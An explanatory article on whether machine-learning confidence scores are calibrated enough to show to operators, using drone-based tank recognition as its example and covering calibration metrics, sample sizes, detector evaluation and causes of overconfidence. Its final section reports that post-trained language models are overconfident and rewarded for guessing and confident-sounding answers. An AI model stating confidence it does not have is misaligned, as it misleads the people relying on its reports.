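# Are machine-learning confidence scores calibrated enough to show to operators?

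## What does a confidence score tell an operator, and what would make it true?

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to an output, and people usually read it as the probability that the output is correct. Image classifiers, speech recognition software and diagnostic programs produce these scores, as does aided target recognition software, which marks and labels possible targets in sensor data for a person to judge. The operator is the person who sees the output and decides or acts on it.

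When software labels a vehicle in drone footage "tank, 92%", an operator will naturally read this as a 92% chance that the vehicle is a tank. That reading may be correct, but the way the model computes the number does not guarantee that it is.

### From logits to a percentage

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Suppose the classes are tank, troop carrier, truck and car. The network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be positive or negative, and it has meaning only in comparison with the other logits. Suppose the logits for the vehicle on the road are 4.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.0.

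A formula named softmax then turns the logits into shares. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the share of class i is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) describes this as the usual way deep networks produce class probabilities. In the example, the shares are 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the software displays the largest with its label.

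Softmax guarantees only that these shares have the form of probabilities. Doubling all four logits raises the tank's share to 99.6%, and halving them lowers it to 68%. The label stays "tank" in both cases because, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, dividing every logit by the same positive constant never changes which class ranks first. So a network can be equally good at naming vehicles with any of the three numbers on the screen, though at most one of them can be right. The shares also cover only the listed classes, so even a farm tractor would get four shares that add up to one.

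Training gives some reason to expect calibrated scores. Networks commonly learn by minimising the negative log likelihood, which on average is lowest exactly when the shares equal the true class probabilities. But *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), an audit of models that choose among options written in text, describes this kind of incentive as a property of the training objective and "not a guarantee about a trained model on a new distribution". *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) warns that people often treat the largest softmax value as the model's confidence, although it is not a true probability of being correct.

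Brom and Weigang found three formulas for "confidence" in the two systems they audited. The first is the largest share. The second rescales that share so that an even split between the classes counts as zero, and the third measures how concentrated the whole set of shares is. For the vehicle on the road, they give 92%, 89% and 75%. Only the largest share is meant as the chance of being right, so to interpret the number, an operator needs to know which formula produced it.

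### Calibration

The operator's reading is true if the scores match the record. A model is calibrated when 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are correct, 92% of those it scores at 92% are correct, and so on at every level. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where Ŷ is the label the model gives, Y is the true label and P̂ is the score. To check this for the drone, someone would collect 100 images that the model scored at about 92% and establish the ground truth for each. Ground truth is the confirmed fact against which an output counts as right or wrong, for instance the report of a patrol that walked up to the vehicle. If about 92 of the labels hold up, the score is sound at that level. If only 75 do, the model is overconfident there, and if 99 do, it is underconfident. (The average size of this gap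 over groups of similar scores is the expected calibration error, the usual summary figure.)

Even when a confidence score is calibrated, some predictions will be wrong. Bennette and colleagues note that 30% of predictions made with 70% confidence should be wrong. Similarly, if eight of 100 outputs at 92% confidence wrongly identify something as a tank, that isn't a sign of a fault in the score. A long run of outputs at 92% with no errors would be a sign that the score is too low.

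### Accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is the share of all outputs that are correct, whatever their scores. A model that is right 95% of the time but gives every output a score of 99.9% is accurate but overconfident. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor classifier, for example if it is right 60% of the time and gives every output a score of 60%.

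Discrimination is how well the score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), as a bet that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so changing their values without changing their order doesn't affect the AUROC.

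Suppose four models label the same 100 vehicles and each gets 70 right. They differ only in their confidence scores. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one). A lower Brier score is better.

| Model | Scores it attaches | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
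| A | 70% to all 100 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% to 50 (45 right), 50% to 50 (25 right) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.170 |
| C | 99% to 50 (45 right), 80% to 50 (25 right) | No | 0.74 | 0.219 |
| D | 100% to the 70 right, 0% to the 30 wrong | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |

Model A always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an operator decide which vehicle deserves a second look. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the same example with weather forecasts. Rain falls every other day, one forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, and another forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that a score fixed at the base rate has a calibration error of zero, just like a score that is always right, even though it is useless for decisions. A supplier who reports only a low calibration error has therefore not shown that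 the score is useful to an operator.

Model C sorts the vehicles exactly as well as B, but its confidence scores are too high, and its Brier score is worse even than A's. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) expresses the average Brier score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a fixed term for how uncertain the outcomes are. For C that is 0.049 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.219, so miscalibration worsens the score slightly more than discrimination improves it. B has the same discrimination and no miscalibration, so its score is 0.170.

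### The group and the single case

Even if a score of 92% is calibrated, it means that about 92% of the many vehicles given that score are tanks, and any one of them either is a tank or is not. Brom and Weigang write that calibration "says nothing about any single answer", and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, also warn against interpreting a score as an individual probability.

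Part of the difficulty is that one score can cover different kinds of cases. Suppose half of the outputs scored at 92% come from clear views, where the label is right 99% of the time, and half from hazy views, where it is right 85% of the time. The average is 92%, so the model passes a calibration test, but the score is too low for the clear views and too high for the hazy ones. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration as a control on averages. It uses a separate term, grouping loss, for the variation within a single score, because correcting the level of the scores does not change that variation.

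Requiring calibration in every group does not work, and Hu (2024) shows why in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Hu writes about risk scores for people, but the argument also applies here. Any single case belongs to many groups at once. The vehicle belongs to the group of all outputs scored 92%, but also to the narrower groups of "tank" outputs scored 92%, those at dusk, and those on this road. The frequency of correct labels may differ in each group, and calibration over the first does not settle which frequency should apply to this case. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more groups does not solve it, because for any imperfect model one can define the group of cases that the model gets wrong, where the scores are bound to fail, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group.

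A calibrated "tank, 92%" means only that outputs with this score have been right 92% of the time. An operator who knows nothing else about the vehicle can reasonably act on that figure, but one who can see haze, or who knows that a friendly convoy is due on the road, has good reason to adjust it.

### Why the level of the number matters

An operator choosing which of twenty boxes to inspect first needs only scores that rank the boxes well, but deciding whether to act on one box requires a score that matches how often such labels are right. Suppose that acting on a wrong label causes a loss of 9 units, holding back when the label is right causes a loss of 1, and correct decisions cause no loss. If p is the true frequency with which such labels are right, the average loss is 9(1 − p) from acting and p from holding back, so acting has the lower average loss only when p is above 0.9. In general,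 the threshold is the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of the two losses.

The rule goes back at least to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Elkan stressed that, as a consequence, it can be right to act as if the less probable answer were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the same way, an operator who sees a calibrated score of 85% should hold back even though the vehicle is very probably a tank.

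Now suppose the model is overconfident, so that outputs scored 95% are right only 80% of the time. The operator acts because 95% is above the 90% threshold. If the score were accurate, acting would lose 0.45 units on average and holding back would lose 0.95. At the true rate of 80%, acting loses 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 units and holding back would lose 0.8, so the wrong score adds one unit of loss per case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive the general formula. When a wrong score puts the decision on the wrong side of the threshold, the added loss is the sum of the losses from the two kinds of error (9 + 1) times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, here 10 × 0.1. If the wrong score doesn't change the decision, it adds no loss.

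Miscalibration therefore does harm only when it puts a score on the wrong side of the line. With these losses, a model whose 99% outputs are right 93% of the time is overconfident, but the operator loses nothing because both figures are above the line. If a model's 85% outputs are right 95% of the time, its underconfidence makes the operator needlessly cautious, which wastes half a unit per case. "Tank, 92%" is only two points above the line, so a small error in the score could reverse the decision. Model A's constant 70% is always below the line, so it never changes what the operator does.

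An operator who knew the true frequency behind each score could also move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this works equally well as long as higher scores go with higher frequencies, but it requires the same knowledge.

Operators can often also refer a case for a second look. If every referral has the same cost, Brom and Weigang's rule is to act without one only when the score exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the referral cost to the cost of a wrong action. If those costs are 1 and 9 units, the threshold is about 89%. This rule, too, is the best one only if the score is calibrated. Brom and Weigang leave the costs, which do not come from statistics, to whoever is accountable for the process. For a drone crew's display, someone has to decide how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed tank.

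### Changed conditions and human reliance

Calibration is always relative to the population of cases on which someone checked the scores. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. The difference can be only in how common things are. Suppose that half the vehicles in the test data were tanks and that the model's 92% was accurate there. On a road where only one vehicle in ten is a tank, the true figure is about 56% by Bayes' rule, even if tanks and other vehicles look just as they did before.

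*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from military coalitions in which a classifier has learned to tell vehicles apart partly by their camouflage, and the enemy then introduces a new pattern.

Over-reliance means that an operator accepts wrong advice from a machine, and under-reliance means that they reject correct advice. Tomsett and colleagues use "trust calibration" for the process by which people match their trust to what a system can do. This differs from the calibration of the system's scores, since an operator can still take a perfectly calibrated 92% for certainty or dismiss it after one memorable mistake. With the values used above, each case of over-reliance adds nine units of loss and each case of under-reliance adds one.

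## How is calibration measured, and how many checked cases does it take?

To measure calibration, a tester has to compare scores with ground truth over groups of cases, and the choice of groups affects the result.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

In the usual procedure, described by Guo and colleagues, the tester divides the scale from 0 to 100% into equal-width bins, sorts the outputs into them by confidence score, and computes the average confidence and accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's fall below it, and an underconfident model's rise above it.

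The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With M bins, n outputs in all and n_m outputs in bin m, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose the vehicle classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and the tester uses five bins. The lowest bin stays empty, because with four classes the largest share cannot be below 25%.

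| Scores | Outputs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 50 | 36% | 20 | 40% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 40–60% | 150 | 52% | 75 | 50% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 71% | 130 | 65% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 80–100% | 600 | 94% | 510 | 85% | 9 | 5.4 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 7.1 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here 9 points). They warn that a reliability diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds. In this example the top bin accounts for most of the ECE, but a plot would give it a point the same size as the one for the lowest bin, which holds 50 outputs.

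### Where ECE misleads

Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Suppose half the outputs in the 80–100% bin have a score of 85% and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have a score of 95% and are right 85% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin shows no gap. If the tester splits the bin at 90%, each half shows a gap of 10 points. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that the binned figure can be zero for a miscalibrated model and is very sensitive to the choice of bins. Two suppliers' ECE figures are comparable only if both suppliers used the same bins.

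Narrow bins reduce the cancelling but make chance errors larger. If a perfectly calibrated model has a bin in which 90% of labels are right in the long run, a sample of 100 cases from that bin will rarely contain exactly 90 correct labels. ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so samples with too many or too few correct labels both raise it. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 2.4 points with 100 cases in the bin, and about 5 points with 20. If every bin behaved this way, a tester who spread 1,000 cases evenly over 50 bins would report an ECE of about 5 points for a model with no calibration error.

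*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) balances the two errors by increasing the number of bins with the cube root of the number of cases, which suggests roughly ten bins for 1,000 cases. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases.

### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also counts discrimination, and the same bins give the three terms of Resin's split. If all outputs in a bin have the same score, and acc is the accuracy over all outputs, then

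$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration. The resolution term measures discrimination, and it grows as the bins' accuracies differ more. Replacing every score in the table with its bin's average gives a Brier score of 0.0057 (reliability) − 0.0233 (resolution) + 0.1948 (uncertainty) = 0.1772. Correcting the scores perfectly would therefore lower the Brier score only from 0.177 to about 0.171. The uncertainty term is by far the largest, and it depends only on overall accuracy, so Brier scores can differ between two test sets even when the confidence scores are equally good.

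Log loss is another name for the negative log likelihood that networks minimise in training. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalising confident errors more heavily. If a wrong label's score rises from 94% to 99.9%, the squared error grows only from 0.88 to 1.00, but the log loss grows from 2.8 to 6.9. Log loss has no upper limit.

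When AUROC measures error detection, each model is tested on a different set of errors, because each makes its own. A model that no longer makes easily detected errors may have a lower AUROC than a weaker model that still does.

| Measure | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 7.1 points | How far is confidence from accuracy, on average? |
| Brier score | 0.177 | How close are the scores to the outcomes, counting both calibration and discrimination? |
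| Log loss | 0.554 | How much probability did the model give to the truth, with heavy penalties for confident errors? |
| AUROC | 0.70 | How often does a correct label have a higher score than a wrong one? |

A supplier can improve some of these figures without improving others. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports one result in which correcting a detector's scores cut the calibration error from 15.3 to 2.2 points and the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.142. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, stayed at 0.920. The corrected scores would give an operator better probabilities but would not improve decisions about which detections to check first.

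### How many cases to check

If a share p of the labels in a bin is right in the long run, the accuracy in a sample of n independent cases will be within the following margin of p about 95% of the time:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a tester checks 100 cases and finds 90 correct labels, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true accuracy could still be 85% or 95%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 860 cases. "Tank, 92%" was only 2 points above the earlier threshold for acting. At 92% accuracy, a 2-point margin requires checking about 700 outputs with that score.

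The margins in the table above are about 14, 8, 7 and 3 points, from the lowest bin to the highest. Only the top bin has a gap clearly larger than its margin, so checking 1,000 vehicles shows little more than that the high scores are too high. Only one output in 20 falls in the lowest bin, so getting 100 cases there would take about 2,000 checks in total.

Many more checked cases are needed when calibration has to hold in several sensing conditions. Ten bins in each of five conditions, at 100 cases per bin, require 5,000 checked cases even if the cases fall evenly into the bins. At 90% accuracy, a margin of error of 2 percentage points in every bin would take about 43,000 cases.

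The formula fails for scores near 100%, where errors are rare. If a tester finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%. It takes about 300 cases without an error to support a claim of at least 99% accuracy.

All of these figures assume independent cases, but frames from the same drone video are not independent. If 100 frames show ten vehicles, and the model is either right about a vehicle in all its frames or wrong in all of them, the tester has ten cases and a margin of about 19 points. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a reconnaissance robot, sensibly counts each encounter with an object as one event in its planned tests, however many frames the encounter spans. It also requires enough independent evidence in a subgroup, such as one kind of lighting, before anyone interprets that subgroup's result.

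### Can a measure be both testable and useful?

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, say that a calibration measure should be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a low value limits the harm from acting on the scores. The exact ECE, without bins, is actionable but not testable. If scores can take any value, hardly any two outputs share one, so a sample cannot reveal the accuracy at a score of exactly 91.7% unless the tester assumes that nearby scores have similar accuracy. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem that, for any method of estimating the squared version of ECE, there are cases where the average estimate is off by a fixed amount, however large the sample.

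A measure that is easier to estimate may be of little use for decisions. Rossellini and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the vehicle classifier. Suppose 75% of the labels are right and every score is 75%, which is perfectly calibrated. Now lower the scores of the right labels to 74.9% and raise those of the wrong ones to 75.1%. Distance from calibration is the average change needed to reach the nearest calibrated set of scores. It stays at or below 0.1 points, while the exact ECE jumps to 37.6 points. The jump is justified for an operator who acts on scores of 75% and above, because that operator would now act on every wrong label and none of the right ones.

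Their compromise is the cutoff calibration error. For any range of scores, the tester adds up outcome minus score for the outputs in that range and divides by the total number of outputs. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value over all ranges. In the earlier example, where the gaps cancelled and the single bin showed no error, it is 5 points. If the losses from the two kinds of mistake are scaled to add up to 1, the best order-preserving correction would reduce the loss from acting on the scores at a fixed threshold by at most twice this measure.

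Its guarantee is loose, however. By the formula, it would take about 1.26 million cases to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 2 points of the true value. That is a worst-case bound, and typical errors should be much smaller, but the theorem does not show that a few hundred cases are enough.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving corrections leave out some kinds of miscalibration. They prove that no measure can be testable in their sense and also protect every decision-maker who treats each score as an exact probability. They propose that people round the score before acting on it. The loss that any change of action could have avoided is then at most twice the binned ECE. They also introduce a soft-binned measure that needs fewer cases for the same precision. This supports displaying "about 90%" instead of "91.7%", since a tester can check the rounded figure.

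Chatterjee and Barber use the exact scores instead of grouping them into bins. They sort the outputs by score, subtract each score from its outcome, multiply the differences for neighbouring outputs and average the products. In a calibrated model, the chance errors of neighbours are unrelated, so the products average out to zero. This removes the upward bias of the binned figure, but the method can still miss errors that change sign rapidly from one score to the next.

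### What changes for object detectors

An image classifier gives one label per image, but an object detector returns any number of boxes, each with a label and a score. A box almost never fits an object exactly, so the tester has to decide how close it must be to count as correct. The standard measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together.

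Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, count a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds a set value, such as 0.5. They consider a detector calibrated if its confidence matches its precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, at every box position and size. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) uses the ECE formula with precision in place of accuracy.

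The matching rule can change the result a great deal. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied the detection of people in infrared drone images. If a box is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically, its IoU is about 0.87 for a person who fills 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one who fills 4 by 12. The usual rule counts the second detection as an error, even though the box is almost on the person. Zhang and Su instead use a measure based on the distance between the boxes. At a cutoff of 0.5 on each scale, 80.2% of the detections that they had matched to a person are correct by IoU and 97.1% by their measure. If every one of those detections had a score of 90%, the scores would be overconfident by IoU and underconfident by the distance measure.

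Their rule may be too generous, though. At that cutoff, it accepts a same-sized box up to about 11 pixels away, which may not overlap a person four pixels wide. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) also matches by distance, but it measures in metres on the ground and uses a 2-metre limit when counting errors. An operator who wants to know whether there is a tank at a location can interpret a limit in metres more easily than either image measure.

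Duplicate boxes can also be counted in different ways. If a detector draws two boxes on one tank, *Zephyron*'s rule counts one as correct and the other as a false alarm, while *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) deliberately accepts both when it trains its scores. Detectors often delete overlapping boxes before display, which can bias the evaluation, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022). A test meant for operators should use the boxes that reach the screen.

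The software discards detections that score below a threshold, so the threshold determines which boxes reach the screen. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) found that the common practice was to measure calibration on detections scored above 0.30 but accuracy on the 100 highest-scored detections in each image. The fixed threshold favoured some models. One detector had the worst D-ECE at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Average precision, the usual accuracy measure, does not reveal the problem because it uses the scores only to sort the detections, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) points out.

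Kuzucu and colleagues proposed choosing a threshold for each model and measuring both properties on the detections that remain. They also proposed that the score match the IoU, so a box with an IoU of 0.74 would ideally score 74%. A machine can use this score as a measure of how well the box fits, but an operator would probably misread it as a 74% chance that the object is there.

Calibration measures for reported detections do not cover the objects the detector misses. Küppers and colleagues explain that a missed object has no score to correct, so a tester who sees only the final detections cannot calibrate for recall, the share of real objects found. For one of the strongest detectors Kuzucu and colleagues tested, 89.9% of detections were correct, and it found 77.3% of the objects. Its calibration error does not include the 22.7% it missed. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh,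 Hambarde and Proença (2026) therefore recommend reporting calibration error together with separate measures of missed objects and box errors.

Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but adds false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a separate threshold for each condition in two collections of road images, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. These thresholds produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image.

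Even with a low threshold, an empty screen does not tell operators the probability that the road is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive that probability from the scores of two ordinary detectors. A correction fitted to regions of one size reduced the calibration error for that size from 0.99 to 0.002, but results for other sizes were about as bad as with no correction.

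## Why are neural networks overconfident, and are the newest models better?

When researchers apply these measures to neural networks, they often find that the confidence scores are too high. Tests in 2005 found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that newer networks no longer did. They compared two designs on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.9 points, while a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, had an ECE of 16.5 points. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

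### How training raises the scores

Guo and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the log loss that networks minimise in training. When the label is right, this loss keeps falling as the score rises towards 100%. If the vehicle scored "tank, 92%" is a training image and the label is right, its loss is 0.082. Doubling its four logits leaves the label unchanged, raises the score to 99.6% and cuts the loss to 0.004. So once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits, which raises confidence without improving accuracy.

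Such high scores are justified on the training images, where nearly all the labels are right, but not on new images. Suppose that 8 of every 100 new vehicles with these logits are really trucks. Doubling the logits then raises the average loss from 0.38 to 0.60, because the loss on each truck grows from 3.8 to 7.4. The training loss doesn't include these errors, so minimizing it doesn't bring the logits back down.

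Guo and colleagues saw this while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the log loss on test images began to rise again while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. An engineer who picks the version with the fewest errors will therefore get an overconfident one.

They also varied four features of the networks:

- **Depth:** they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and the ECE grew substantially.
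- **Width:** they added filters to a 14-layer ResNet, with the same result.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the values passed between layers to keep training stable: it made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.
- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights: in a 110-layer ResNet, more of it kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

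The best image classifiers of 2015 used at most a tenth of the weight decay used in earlier years, so common practice was moving in the wrong direction for calibration. Guo and colleagues did not claim to prove that any of these features causes overconfidence. The size of the problem also depended on the task. On photographs of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had an error rate of only 2% and an ECE of 0.4 points.

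The same pattern appears in more recent models. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a ResNet, a vision transformer and an 8-billion-parameter language model through training. In all three, the ECE was lowest early in training, and further training added little accuracy but a good deal of calibration error. The ResNet reached its lowest ECE at about the 60th of 200 passes through the data. Images that still had low scores at that point ended up scoring almost as high as the easy images.

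### Architecture and adaptation

By 2021, some image classifiers no longer fitted the trend Guo and colleagues had described. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two families, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither uses convolution, which slides small filters across an image and is the basis of LeNet and ResNet.

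Neither model size nor the amount of training data explained the difference. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated. One large Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7 points, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0 points. When Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a ResNet-based model first trained on 1.3 million and on 300 million images, both had an ECE of about 1.85 points after temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted constant). They concluded that architecture matters a great deal, but could only speculate about why.

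Most of the models were still slightly overconfident, but one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was clearly underconfident. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the right class somewhat below 100%. Minderer and colleagues suspect that label smoothing explains the family's low confidence scores. If so, developers can raise or lower confidence scores by changing the training target.

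Part of the apparent link between accuracy and calibration comes from how calibration is measured. For a set of ResNet-based models, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate ones had a higher or lower expected calibration error (ECE) depending on how many bins the researchers used to calculate it. Their results describe models from 2021, and those of Guo and colleagues describe models from 2017, so neither study establishes how well calibrated a product built today will be.

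A well-calibrated model can also lose its calibration when someone adapts it to a new task. CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, was well calibrated for its accuracy in the 2021 tests. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of tuning the text that goes with the class names, using 16 example images per class. The tuned model was underconfident on the classes in the examples and overconfident on new classes. If a military user tuned such a model on ten known vehicle types and later added an eleventh by name, its scores could be too low for the first ten and too high for the eleventh.

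### Far from the training data

A network's confidence can rise when an image looks like nothing in its training data, although an operator might expect it to drop. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens in ReLU networks, a very common type, if the input moves far enough away from the training data.

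A ReLU is a simple unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. Beyond some point the input stays in one region for good, and from there the logit of class k is αs_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are fixed numbers. If class k has the largest slope s_k, its share is

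$$\hat p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha(s_k-s_l)+(a_l-a_k)}}$$

As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the share approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear functions in a region. Temperature scaling does not help, because the score still approaches 100% after the logits are divided by a constant, just at larger values of α.

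Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a limited range and α therefore cannot grow forever. But in their experiments, networks were still overconfident on unfamiliar images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and then gave it other kinds of images. A network with no basis for choosing between ten classes should give each 10%. The average top score was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise.

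A network can learn to give low scores to noise. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give all ten classes equal scores on them. The average score then fell to 10% on noise and 33% on images of house numbers. But it stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images but show other kinds of objects. A drone crew is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar vehicle than random noise, and that case is closer to the CIFAR-100 photographs, on which scores remained high.

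The theorem covers networks whose layers are all piecewise linear, including most ResNets. It does not cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, but their scores may still stay high on unfamiliar images.

### Two kinds of confidence in language models

Language models now also advise operators, and vision-language models can answer written questions about images, such as "What vehicle is this?" Their confidence can mean two things.

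These models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a logit for every entry in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Internal confidence comes from these probabilities. If the answer is "tank", a developer can look up the probability the model gave that word, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer means "tank".

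Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates "90%" like any other text, and nothing in the software forces that number to match the probability the model assigned to an answer such as "tank". Companies that sell access to large models often do not reveal those probabilities, so an operator may have only the stated number.

Base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next token of existing text, usually have well-calibrated internal confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly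 all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest.

Their explanation again starts from the log loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favourite answers but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce the loss, so training should produce that shift if it is easy to learn. It is easy only if the model can predict from the question alone, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed. This explains why calibration broke down in mathematics when base models wrote out their reasoning first, since the final answer then depends on steps the model has not yet written. On school-level word problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the 50 attempts, so the models were underconfident.

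This seems to conflict with the mechanism Guo and colleagues described, because both base models and image classifiers minimise log loss. The two probably differ because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty, so a base model does not get almost every training case right. It can do so when fine-tuned on a small set of questions with fixed answers, which would explain why the language model Xie and colleagues fine-tuned became overconfident.

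### What post-training does to each

Companies turn base models into assistants through post-training. It usually begins with examples of good answers and continues with methods that reward answers people prefer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Internal confidence was fairly well calibrated in the base version and in the version trained further on example answers, still by minimising log loss. Calibration was much worse in the third version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across their experiments, post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and mostly overconfident. Rewarding the preferred answer does not train a model to keep 30% of its probability on alternatives when it is wrong 30% of the time.

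Training and evaluation can both reward confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the models which grade answers during RLHF often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores encourage guessing. It also cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

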